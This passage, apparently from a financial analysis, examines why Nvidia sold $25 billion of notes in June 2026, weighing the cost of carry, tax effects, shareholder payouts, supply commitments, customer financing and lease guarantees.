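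The swaps jumped the next day, a Monday, so Monday's news can't have caused the loss. Nvidia's figure also combines changes in Treasury yields with changes in its own spread. Other technology companies' long bonds were falling at the time. By the start of August, Oracle's long notes yielded nearly 7.8% and SpaceX's thirty-year notes 7.3%, according to *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026). Nvidia had sold its thirty-year notes at 5.628%.

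The swap prices suggest how much value the new five-year notes could have lost later. If the notes' spread had risen from 35 basis points to 82, with Treasury yields unchanged, they would have lost about $20 per $1,000. Swaps and notes don't move in step, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate of the notes' price.

Coverage of November's fall in AI shares and of Huang's departure gives no reliable figures for the June notes. The prices exist, because American dealers have to report their corporate bond trades, but the press focused on the shares. Spivak (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Exit Hit Bonds and Gold Harder Than Stocks. Why?* that Nvidia's stock fell by nearly 20% at one point after Huang left and closed a little over 4% lower. "Bonds" in that title refers to the wider bond market, which fell as investors appeared to raise cash. The June notes may therefore have lost value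 that day even if nobody thought Nvidia more likely to default.

The general trend in AI companies' debt is clearer. Daily Chartbook's *Credit spreads on hyperscalers and big chip companies have blown out* (2026) reported the widening in its headline on 12 November. Nvidia is one of the big chip companies, but the headline doesn't show how far its own spreads moved.

Huang's return on 23 November helped the shares much more than it helped AI debt. The stock rose 31% that Monday and fell more than 6% on Tuesday, by which time hyperscalers' spreads had lost their recent improvement, according to Mark. On Wednesday, S&P put Nvidia's rating under review, while Moody's affirmed the company's Aa1 rating and stable outlook. 郑 reported that Moody's thought Huang's return had restored continuity in Nvidia's strategy but had not resolved the company's dependence on one person.

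## What it costs to borrow and keep the cash, and what shareholders gain

Nvidia could have freed $25 billion in June without borrowing by using about half of the $50.3 billion it held in cash and bonds, but it would have lost the interest on that money. By issuing notes, it kept that interest but agreed to pay a higher rate on the same amount. The yearly difference between the interest it pays and the interest it earns is called the cost of carry.

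### The cost of carry

If Nvidia had bought Treasuries with the same maturities as its notes, it would have lost only the spread, about $106 million a year. But it would have had to put $6.5 billion into Treasuries due in twenty or thirty years, whose prices can swing widely. In April, all the debt securities Nvidia held were due within five years.

Two-year Treasuries are a more realistic place for the cash. They yielded 4.073% when Nvidia priced the notes, which had an average yield of 4.86% (4.858% before rounding). In millions of dollars a year:

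25,000 × (0.04858 − 0.04073) ≈ 196

A company deducts the interest it pays from its taxable income and pays tax on the interest it receives, so the tax system absorbs part of the loss. At the federal rate of 21%:

196 × (1 − 0.21) ≈ 155

Both results hold only if Nvidia invests the full $25 billion, keeps all seven tranches outstanding and can always reinvest at 4.073%. They exclude state taxes and the cost of selling the notes. The 21% tax rate is also an assumption. Nvidia's overall rate was only 16.6% in the quarter to April, lowered by tax breaks for foreign-derived income, research and pay in shares. If deducting interest saved Nvidia only 16.6% of that interest, the cost after tax would be $164 million.

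According to its accounts, Nvidia received $540 million of interest in that quarter on an average reserve of about $50 billion, or roughly 4.3% a year. That is slightly more than two-year Treasuries paid in June, perhaps because over a quarter of the reserve was in other companies' bonds.

| Where the $25 billion sits | Return | Yearly cost ($ million) | After 21% tax ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
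| Treasuries matching each tranche | 4.43% | 106 | 84 |
| The same mix as Nvidia's reserve | 4.32% | 135 | 106 |
| Two-year Treasuries | 4.07% | 196 | 155 |
| Short-term investments after a fall in yields | 3.00% | 465 | 367 |

The last row is there because Nvidia pays a fixed rate on the bonds but earns a variable rate on the cash. If short-term yields fell to 3%, the cost of carry would more than double. If they rose above 4.86%, Nvidia would make money by holding the cash.

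The two longest tranches account for about half of the $196 million but raised only 26% of the money. A company that wanted a bigger cash reserve for a few years could have left them out and cut the cost by about half. Nvidia must have had another reason to issue them, such as setting a benchmark at long maturities or raising money it could keep for decades.

Even so, the cost is tiny for Nvidia. At its spring pace, Nvidia generated enough free cash flow to cover the $196 million cost in about nine hours. In the much weaker second quarter, that took about twenty hours. After tax, the cost is $155 million, or less than a cent a year for each of its 24.2 billion shares. The low cost removes one objection to the idea that Nvidia borrowed money it did not yet need, but it does not explain why Nvidia would do so.

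### Why debt can be cheaper than equity

Lenders accept a lower return than shareholders because the company must pay them a fixed amount first. Shareholders get whatever is left, which may be nothing, so they expect a higher return on average. Taxes widen the gap because a company can deduct interest but not dividends or share buybacks. With interest deducted at a 21% tax rate, the June notes cost Nvidia about 3.8% a year.

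This is why Robert Schiffman of Bloomberg Intelligence argues that relatively cheap long-term debt could lower Nvidia's average cost of capital. But a low interest rate is not enough to support that argument. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, without taxes, default costs and similar frictions, the way a company finances itself does not change its value.

A hypothetical company earns $100 a year forever, has no debt and pays no tax. If investors want a 10% return for the risk, its shares are worth $1,000. The company then borrows $200 at 5% to buy back shares. Lenders now receive $10 a year and the remaining shareholders receive $90. According to Modigliani and Miller, the debt and shares together are still worth $1,000, so the remaining shares must be worth $800.

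Suppose they traded at $850 instead. Someone who owned a tenth of them could sell for $85, borrow $20 at 5% and pay $100 for a tenth of an identical company without debt. This investor would have $5 left over, and would collect $10 a year and pay $1 in interest, which leaves the same $9 a year as before. Investors would keep making that trade until the price fell to $800.

At $800, shareholders earn 11.25% instead of 10%, because the lenders' prior claim has made their own income riskier. The average cost of the company's money has not moved:

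0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 11.25% = 10%

So a company can replace expensive equity with cheap debt and gain nothing, because the equity that remains becomes more expensive.

### What taxes and default risk change

With a 21% tax, each dollar of interest saves the company 21 cents. If it never repaid the debt, those savings would be worth 21% of the amount it owed, or $5.25 billion on Nvidia's $25 billion. Nvidia does have to repay, mostly within ten years. Discounted at each tranche's own yield, the savings over the notes' scheduled lives are worth about $1.9 billion. (US law also caps the deduction for net interest, but Nvidia earned more interest than it paid, so the cap should not affect it.)

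The risk of default is a reason to borrow less. A heavily indebted company may lose customers, suppliers and employees who doubt its future, and it may cancel good projects to save cash for its lenders. Bankruptcy also brings large legal costs. Economists therefore often describe borrowing as a trade-off, in which a company takes on debt until the tax saved on another dollar no longer outweighs the added risk of financial distress. By that standard Nvidia owes very little, and it could borrow much more before the expected costs of distress became large.

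But with so little debt, it also gains very little relative to its size. Nvidia's shares closed at $210.69 on 18 June, according to TIKR's *NVIDIA Just Raised $25 Billion in Its Biggest Bond Deal Ever*, which made the company worth about $5.1 trillion. The $1.9 billion of tax savings is 0.04% of that. If shareholders want a 10% return and Nvidia keeps the $25 billion of debt permanently, Modigliani and Miller's later formula with taxes gives this fall in its average cost of capital:

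10% × 0.21 × 25 / 5,100 ≈ 0.01 percentage points

Lowering its cost of capital by one basis point would not change any investment decision at Nvidia. To lower it by 20 basis points, the company would have to owe around $500 billion, and it could hardly keep its AA rating with that much debt.

The tax saving from borrowing also nearly disappears while Nvidia keeps the cash. Interest on the notes costs about $1.21 billion a year and reduces Nvidia's tax by roughly $255 million, but $25 billion of two-year Treasuries would earn about $1.02 billion a year, on which the company would owe $214 million. Nvidia could have saved tax more simply by paying out part of its existing reserve, which was earning over $2 billion of taxable interest a year. Tax can therefore help explain borrowing to pay shareholders or to invest, but not borrowing to hold Treasuries.

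### What Nvidia promised its shareholders

On 18 May, four weeks before the bond sale, Nvidia's board authorized another $80 billion of share buybacks. In April, about $38.5 billion of the earlier authorization remained, so the new total was close to $118.5 billion. The board also raised the quarterly dividend from $0.01 to $0.25 a share that day. The dividend now costs about $6 billion a quarter, so a year of payments takes almost as much as Nvidia borrowed. Nvidia paid the first dividend at the new rate on 26 June, eight days after it received the bond money.

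The board decides on each dividend separately, but in practice dividends are harder to cut than buybacks because investors tend to read a cut as a sign of trouble. Kress said at a Bank of America conference that the dividend increase was the first meaningful one since she joined Nvidia more than a decade earlier, according to MetaTrader. She also repeated the company's commitment to return at least half of its free cash flow to shareholders.

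Borrowing could help Nvidia keep such a promise through a weak quarter like the one management expected after the spring. With $25 billion from lenders, Nvidia could keep its reserve for other uses and still buy shares at the usual pace, rather than slow the buybacks just after announcing a larger program.

Commentators linked the bonds to shareholder returns, but Nvidia did not. TIKR's post described the notes as cheap long-term capital for both growth and shareholder returns. The Miami Herald was more cautious, listing shareholder returns alongside acquisitions and research as options that debt keeps open for a company. In the Reuters report that China Daily (2026) carried, neither Nvidia's spokesperson nor the source who described the benchmark motive mentioned shareholders.

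In slides for investors in July, Nvidia (2026) wrote that its cash flow and cash balances were funding both its investments and its payments to shareholders, and did not mention the bonds. It also extended its promise to return at least half of its free cash flow to shareholders, which now covers "this year, next year, and beyond". Nvidia has an interest in saying that its own cash funds its buybacks, but it can also pay out half of its free cash flow without borrowing.

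### What a debt-funded buyback would add

If Nvidia had spent the entire $25 billion on its own shares at the 18 June price, it would have bought about 119 million of them, or 0.5% of the total. The remaining shareholders would each own slightly more of the company, and Nvidia would owe about $960 million a year in interest after tax.

At the spring quarter's rate of earnings, borrowing to buy back shares would have slightly reduced earnings per share. Excluding investment gains, Nvidia earned $1.87 a share that quarter, or $7.48 at an annual rate. Borrowing the $210.69 needed to buy back one share would cost $8.09 a year in after-tax interest, more than the $7.48 of earnings it would free up for the remaining shareholders.

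Profits then grew to $2.68 a share on the same basis in the third quarter, or $10.72 a year. At that rate, the buyback would have added about one cent a share. Modigliani and Miller's argument applies here too, so shareholders would get that extra cent in exchange for slightly more risk.

The US also charges companies a 1% tax on the value of their buybacks minus the value of shares they issue to employees. On $25 billion of buybacks, the tax could come to $250 million, more than a year's cost of carry on the notes.

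### Apple's bond sale in 2013

Apple is the best-known case of a cash-rich technology company that borrowed to pay shareholders. In April 2013 it raised its planned buybacks and dividends to a total of $100 billion by the end of 2015, and said it would borrow to help fund them. A week later it sold $17 billion of bonds, even though it held about $145 billion of cash and securities.

About $102 billion of Apple's money was abroad, however, and the US then taxed foreign profits at up to 35% when a company brought them home, less a credit for foreign taxes it had already paid. Without any credit, Apple would have had to bring back about $26.2 billion to have $17 billion left:

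17 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 26.2

Apple would have owed about $9.2 billion in tax if it had brought its foreign cash home. It could instead borrow for ten years at a coupon of 2.40% and leave the cash abroad.

Nvidia had almost nothing to gain in this way. About 70% of Apple's cash was abroad in 2013, but Nvidia held only $1.7 billion, about 3% of its reserve, under any similar limit. Even on that money, the possible charges were foreign and state taxes that Nvidia had not yet recorded.

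Apple had reasons to borrow besides tax. It kept selling bonds after Congress changed the tax law in 2017, including $14 billion in February 2021, and named buybacks and dividends among the possible uses. Interest rates were then far lower than in June 2026, so borrowing cost Apple much less than it cost Nvidia. Apple also told investors directly that debt would help pay for its program of buybacks and dividends. A company with plenty of cash may therefore borrow to pay shareholders, but Nvidia lacked Apple's strongest reason for doing so.

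### The payments after the sale

The strongest support for the shareholder explanation comes from the quarter of the bond sale. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress reported a record $26 billion in payments to shareholders, with $20 billion in buybacks and $6 billion in dividends. Free cash flow was $21.3 billion, so Nvidia paid shareholders 22% more than its free cash flow. If it had limited payments to half of that quarter's free cash flow, it would have had about $4.6 billion for buybacks after the dividend.

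The notes therefore helped Nvidia pay shareholders without shrinking its reserve. Nvidia could have made the payments without borrowing, however, because they exceeded free cash flow by less than $5 billion and it had started the quarter with ten times that sum. The shortfall was also temporary. Over the first half of the year, reported payments were about 66% of free cash flow (Kress put the share at 60%), which left nearly $24 billion for other purposes.

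Kress said in August that Nvidia intended to increase its payments and return excess free cash flow "net of strategic uses". In other words, investments in the business and its partners would come first, and shareholders would get what remained. If so, Nvidia has less reason to borrow to pay shareholders, because it can reduce buybacks when other spending rises. Kress's prepared remarks did not mention the bond sale.

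Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second and equal to 43% of its net income. It had about $99 billion of authorized buybacks left at the end of July, according to Jon Peddie Research. Another $150 billion was then authorized, and $227.3 billion was left in October. By these figures, Nvidia bought back about $22 billion of shares during the quarter, and dividends made up most of the rest of the money it returned.

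The board approved the extra $150 billion in September. According to KSL's *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion*, it was the largest increase any company had announced, ahead of Apple's $110 billion in 2024, and Nvidia's shares were trading near their lowest multiple of earnings in more than a decade. A low multiple makes a buyback more attractive because each dollar buys a claim on more profit.

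Hoffman (2026), in *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback*, described the decision as Huang's bet that he could fund much of the AI buildout and still reward shareholders. In the announcement, Huang again pointed to the company's own money, saying "Our cash generation gives us the capacity to invest" and to return capital.

The September decision came too late to show what Nvidia intended in June, and an authorization does not oblige it to buy anything. It does show how small the bond sale is beside the buyback program. Nvidia expects to carry out the purchases by the end of January 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (2026). From late October, that leaves five quarters. In billions of dollars a quarter:

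227.3 / 5 ≈ 45.5

This is about twice the third quarter's pace. With the dividend, Nvidia would be paying shareholders more than $51 billion a quarter, and the $25 billion from the notes would cover about six weeks of those payments. Over fiscal 2028 the payments would total roughly $206 billion, about three-quarters of the $276 billion of free cash flow that S&P forecast in June. If that forecast is roughly right, Nvidia can pay for the program without borrowing, as long as its investments and other commitments use no more than the remaining $70 billion or so.

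## Purchases, investments and guarantees that could use the cash

By the spring of 2026 Nvidia had promised suppliers, cloud companies, landlords and AI companies more than $200 billion over the coming years. It may have sold the bonds to build a larger reserve as these commitments grew.

This explanation is an inference, since Nvidia did not give it as a reason for the sale. The closest company statement is in Nvidia's May quarterly report, where management wrote that it reviews its access to outside capital "to ensure we can finance future capital requirements and commitments". The sentence refers only to commitments in general, and Nvidia repeated it word for word in August, so it looks like standard wording rather than a hint about the June sale. Among outside analysts, Robert Schiffman came closest to this explanation when he mentioned funding partnerships.

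### What Nvidia had promised by April

Most of these commitments were not on the balance sheet, because Nvidia had not yet received the goods, services or shares it had agreed to pay for.

| Commitments on 26 April 2026 | Total ($ billion) | Due by January 2027 ($ billion) | Room to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, supply and capacity | 119 | 95 | Some, before Nvidia places firm orders |
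| Data center leases not yet begun | 32.4 | Not given | No general right stated |
| Cloud services | 30 | 6 | Nvidia may reduce or end the service |
| Investments in other companies | 27 | 27 | Conditions may not be met |
| Other vendors | 6 | Most of it | Not stated |
| Total | 214.4 | More than 130 | |

The supply agreements let suppliers buy materials based on Nvidia's plans before it places firm orders. Until it places those orders, Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements, though changes may cost extra. Nvidia did not say how much of the $119 billion it could still change, but it warned that it had been placing non-cancelable, non-returnable orders further in advance than it used to.

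Nvidia has already lost money this way. In the spring of 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase obligations after new US export rules stopped it from selling the chip in China, the market it was designed for.

The other commitments were easier to delay or avoid. Nvidia planned to use the rented cloud computing mainly for its own research, which it could scale back. The investments depended on conditions, so some might never happen. Lease payments were spread over terms of three to twenty years, and some leases would not begin until fiscal 2033.

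### Why Nvidia pays for parts before customers pay

Nvidia builds products ahead of the orders it expects, and some parts take more than twelve months to arrive. It has paid deposits and premiums and signed long-term agreements to secure these parts. Customers generally pay shortly after delivery, which may be many months after Nvidia first paid a supplier.

A standard measure of this gap adds the days that goods spend in inventory to the days customers take to pay, then subtracts the days the company takes to pay its own bills. For Nvidia in the quarter to April:

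115 + 45 − 58 = 102 days

By July the gap had grown to about 122 days, mostly because customers were taking longer to pay. The measure leaves out deposits, so the actual wait is longer for some parts.

This affects a fast-growing company more, because it pays now to supply the larger sales it expects next year. Nvidia also had a reason to order earlier than usual. Huang said in August that supply constraints would last "at least through the end of fiscal year '28", according to SiliconANGLE. If he was right, a company that waited for customers' money before ordering parts would risk losing them to competitors.

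### How the commitments grew after the sale

Nvidia's supply commitments were growing quickly before the June bond sale. Fortune (2026) reported that they rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the quarter to January 2026. Nvidia also raised the limit on its commercial paper program to $25 billion in January. The commitments grew much faster after the bond sale. Nvidia reported $279 billion in July, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing, gives $390 billion for October.

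| End of quarter | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Revenue that quarter ($ billion) | Commitments ÷ quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 | 68.1 | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 81.6 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 96.2 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 115.8 | 3.4 |

The last figures published before the bond sale showed Nvidia's commitments growing only slightly faster than its revenue between January and April. The commitments then jumped in the quarter in which it sold the bonds.

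Nvidia attributed July's total mainly to memory chips and manufacturing facilities. Most of the increase was in supply commitments due after fiscal 2027, which grew from $24 billion in April to $187 billion in July. That includes $87 billion due in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029.

The June notes fit those dates fairly well. Only $3.5 billion of them mature before the end of fiscal 2029, so Nvidia can keep the other $21.5 billion through both expensive years. But the notes due in 2046 and 2056 last far longer than any supply agreement Nvidia has described.

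By October, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached a combined $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Costs were also rising, and Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the fourth quarter. On $130 billion of revenue, that would reduce gross profit for the quarter by roughly $4 billion.

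The agreement to buy Hugging Face, which runs a widely used online library of AI models, also came after the bond sale, and nothing connects it to Nvidia's June decision to borrow. The press was already discussing a possible purchase when Nvidia published its August results, and the company's November filing included the agreement. Paying in Nvidia shares would use none of the reserve, while every $10 billion paid in cash would equal 40% of the bond sale.

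### Longer payment terms

Nvidia has also begun to extend credit to certain investment-grade customers, giving them between 90 days and one year to pay on large data center projects. It cited these terms as a reason for the rise in unpaid invoices and said the terms would continue to affect the timing of its cash flow.

Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July, $22.3 billion more than in April. If they had paid as quickly as in the spring, higher sales would have raised the total to about $48 billion. Slower payment accounts for the other $15 billion, an amount equal to 60% of what Nvidia borrowed in June.

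Some customers paid early instead. Nvidia received about $13.9 billion of advance payments in the second quarter, compared with $1.7 billion in the first. Most of that money became revenue within the same quarter, so it offset only a small part of the delay. A rough estimate of what customers paid in each quarter is revenue, minus the rise in unpaid invoices, plus the rise in payments received ahead of revenue. In billions of dollars, for the first quarter and then the second:

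81.6 − 2.2 + 0.5 ≈ 79.9

96.2 − 22.3 + 3.3 ≈ 77.2

Revenue grew by $14.6 billion, but customers paid slightly less than before. This is the best evidence that Nvidia had a practical use for a larger reserve in the months after the bond sale. Management had expected customers to pay more slowly than in the spring, but in July they owed Nvidia for 60 days' worth of sales, well above even January's 51. Nvidia may have been negotiating some of the new payment terms by mid-June, but it has not said when it agreed to them.

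### Investments in companies that use Nvidia's chips

Nvidia owned about $99 billion of equity in other companies in July, up from $82.5 billion in April. It had promised to invest another $25 billion, including $18 billion by January 2027, in AI model makers, companies that finance data centers, and other private businesses.

Some AI model makers buy directly from Nvidia, while others rent computing power from cloud companies that have bought Nvidia's chips. Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud services. It did not name the company, though OpenAI describes itself in the same words.

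An invented case shows why critics object. Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company, which uses the money to rent computing power. The cloud company then spends $6 billion on Nvidia's chips, which cost Nvidia $1.5 billion to make. In billions of dollars, Nvidia's cash has changed by:

−10 + 6 − 1.5 = −5.5

Nvidia reports $6 billion of revenue and $4.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns a stake it bought for $10 billion. The stake may be worth much more if the AI company succeeds, but if the company fails, Nvidia will have spent $10 billion to earn $4.5 billion. Investors who looked only at the revenue would overestimate demand.

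Whether this is a problem depends on whether other investors would have provided the $10 billion. If so, Nvidia would have sold the same chips anyway. If not, Nvidia created the sale with its own money.

Nvidia's share purchases could have funded at most about 24% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. It spent $42.4 billion on equity in those six months, against revenue of $177.8 billion, and the 24% assumes that every dollar came back as chip orders in the same period. The true share is almost certainly lower, because recipients also pay employees and other suppliers, and Nvidia bought shares in some existing businesses for other reasons. But this limit excludes the ways Nvidia supports customers without buying their shares.

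In the second quarter, Nvidia began promising to rent computing capacity from selected AI cloud companies that buy its equipment, typically for six years. If a cloud company sells that capacity to another customer at a better rate, Nvidia owes less and may receive a share of the revenue. If no other customer appears, Nvidia has to pay to use the chips it sold. These promises totaled $36 billion in July, with no payments due before fiscal 2028.

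Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of data center leases that it intends to transfer to other tenants. The leases run for around fifteen years and should begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029. If Nvidia can't find tenants to take them over in time, it will owe the rent itself.

### Guarantees of data center leases

To borrow for a planned data center, the owner usually needs a tenant that lenders trust to pay rent for many years. A young AI company may lack the credit rating to reassure them, even if it has plenty of users. Nvidia can promise to pay if the tenant defaults, which lets the owner borrow partly on Nvidia's credit.

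These guarantees were small before the bond sale. In April the most Nvidia could lose on them was $3.5 billion, and that amount would fall as its partners paid their rent over five to seven years. The partners had put $712 million in escrow. Nvidia also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, in exchange for the guarantees.

The $105 billion of Ohio guarantees that Nvidia signed in August were thirty times as large. They cover only defined parts of the OpenAI affiliate's payments at a site that SB Energy owns, which will have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing load. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins. Construction has nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready in fiscal 2029. Nvidia's exposure to each phase falls over the twenty-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

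In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

The guarantees use no cash unless the tenant defaults, so they gave Nvidia no immediate need for $25 billion. But they make a cash reserve more valuable, because a default would probably coincide with other problems for Nvidia. OpenAI would be most likely to miss its rent if spending on AI collapsed, which would also reduce Nvidia's sales, lower the value of its shares in AI companies, and raise its borrowing costs.

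### The criticism and Nvidia's reply

The complaint that Nvidia finances its own demand therefore applies to more than its investments. Strong customers get longer to pay, while weaker ones may get equity investment, rental promises or guarantees. According to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, the strategy secures demand, power, capacity and customers but increases Nvidia's exposure to financing risk and to the risk that the other party to a deal fails to pay.

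Huang had dismissed the complaint outright. Nvidia gave a fuller defense in its filings, arguing that AI clouds and model makers have plenty of demand for computing power but cannot get long-term infrastructure contracts or investment-grade financing. On this view, Nvidia is helping real customers get the chips they want. The company expects large cloud providers and investment-grade companies to keep securing their own sites.

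Nvidia added in its August earnings release that demand had broadened. A year earlier, it wrote, "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas several leading AI companies were now expanding at once. That reduces Nvidia's dependence on any single customer, but these companies could all rely on the same few investors to pay for their expansion.

Third-quarter sales give each side something. Hyperscalers, which mostly arrange their own financing, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products, more than half of its revenue. But sales to the group that includes AI clouds nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, while hyperscaler sales grew by about 70%. The faster-growing group is the one that includes the companies Nvidia supports. (Some hyperscalers also rent capacity from AI clouds, so the division isn't clean.)

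Nvidia has also tried to bring in outside money. In August it signed preliminary agreements with large investors to set up financing for more than $500 billion of AI infrastructure over time. The investors would assess the risks and provide the funds themselves, although Nvidia may guarantee part of the future value of some equipment. If those plans succeed, Nvidia will need less of its own cash to support customers.

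### What the bond money would cover if customers paid late

The harshest test assumes that customers stop paying entirely while Nvidia pays its suppliers on schedule. In April it had $95 billion of supply payments due over the remaining 40 weeks of the fiscal year, or about 9.2 months. In billions of dollars a month, and then in months:

95 / 9.2 ≈ 10.3

25 / 10.3 ≈ 2.4

Adding the cloud services and investments due in the same period raises the monthly bill to $13.9 billion, so the $25 billion would cover 1.8 months. July's schedule has $120 billion of commitments of all these kinds due within about 6.2 months, and at that rate the $25 billion would cover 1.3 months.

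No plausible event would stop every payment, so a partial delay is a more useful test. Suppose that half of customers' payments had arrived late from the second quarter onward. Customers were paying about $25.7 billion a month, and half of that is $12.9 billion. Nvidia had $7.1 billion a month of free cash flow to absorb the loss. If it suspended buybacks, dividends and new investments, the monthly gap would be:

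12.9 − 7.1 = 5.8

The bond money would fill that gap for about 4.3 months. Nvidia's whole reserve of $56.6 billion in July would have lasted nearly ten months. If Nvidia had made the same payments that quarter without selling the bonds, its reserve would have lasted five and a half months. The sale therefore gave it more time to wait for customers to pay or to renegotiate with suppliers.

A lasting fall in sales would be harder to survive than a delay, because Nvidia would also be stuck with parts it did not need. Product costs are roughly a quarter of revenue, so the $544 billion of revenue that S&P forecast for fiscal 2028 would require about $136 billion of supplies. As of July, Nvidia had committed to $87 billion for that year. If revenue were half the forecast, it would need only $68 billion and would have $19 billion of surplus parts, less than the $25 billion it borrowed. It has since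 made larger commitments, which leave less room for a shortfall in sales.

### How well the reserve explains the sale

While sales hold up, Nvidia does not need the bond money to meet these commitments. Supply payments come out of customers' money before Nvidia calculates its operating cash flow, so setting the full $119 billion against that cash flow would count many of the same costs twice. A fairer comparison is with revenue. Third-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion and the $130 billion forecast for the fourth quarter total about $246 billion, twice the $120 billion of commitments due in those two quarters. In billions of dollars, after estimated operating expenses and tax:

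246 − 120 − 20 − 26 = 80

Late payments would reduce the $80 billion, as would purchases that Nvidia agreed to after July, but most of it would have to be gone before Nvidia needed its reserve to pay suppliers.

The bonds therefore make more sense as insurance than as a way to pay expected bills. That would also explain why Nvidia accepted a cost of carry of roughly $200 million a year, which is tiny compared with the losses it might suffer if it had to sell investments quickly or break agreements with memory makers during a shortage.

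Nvidia's changes to its reserve after the bond sale fit this reading. In April it held $15.1 billion of other companies' bonds. By July it held none, and its Treasuries had grown from $21.9 billion to $45.3 billion. About 87% of its debt securities were due within a year, up from 62%. A company that might need cash quickly in a bad market would choose similar holdings, but so would one that expected to spend the money soon.

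Nvidia's payments to shareholders suggest that it did not urgently need a larger reserve. It paid them about $26 billion in the quarter when it sold the bonds, while its reserve grew by only $6.3 billion, about 25% of what it had borrowed. It could have increased the reserve without any debt by slowing its buybacks. Nvidia may have wanted to keep both its reserve and its payments to shareholders steady, which is a weaker motive than fear of running short of cash.

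The timing also limits what the later figures can show about why Nvidia borrowed. Nvidia sold the bonds seven weeks into a quarter in which its supply commitments rose by $160 billion. Agreements of that size take time to negotiate, so management probably knew in mid-June that some were coming. But the Ohio guarantees came in August and the Hugging Face agreement came after that, and investors who bought the bonds did not have the July or October totals.
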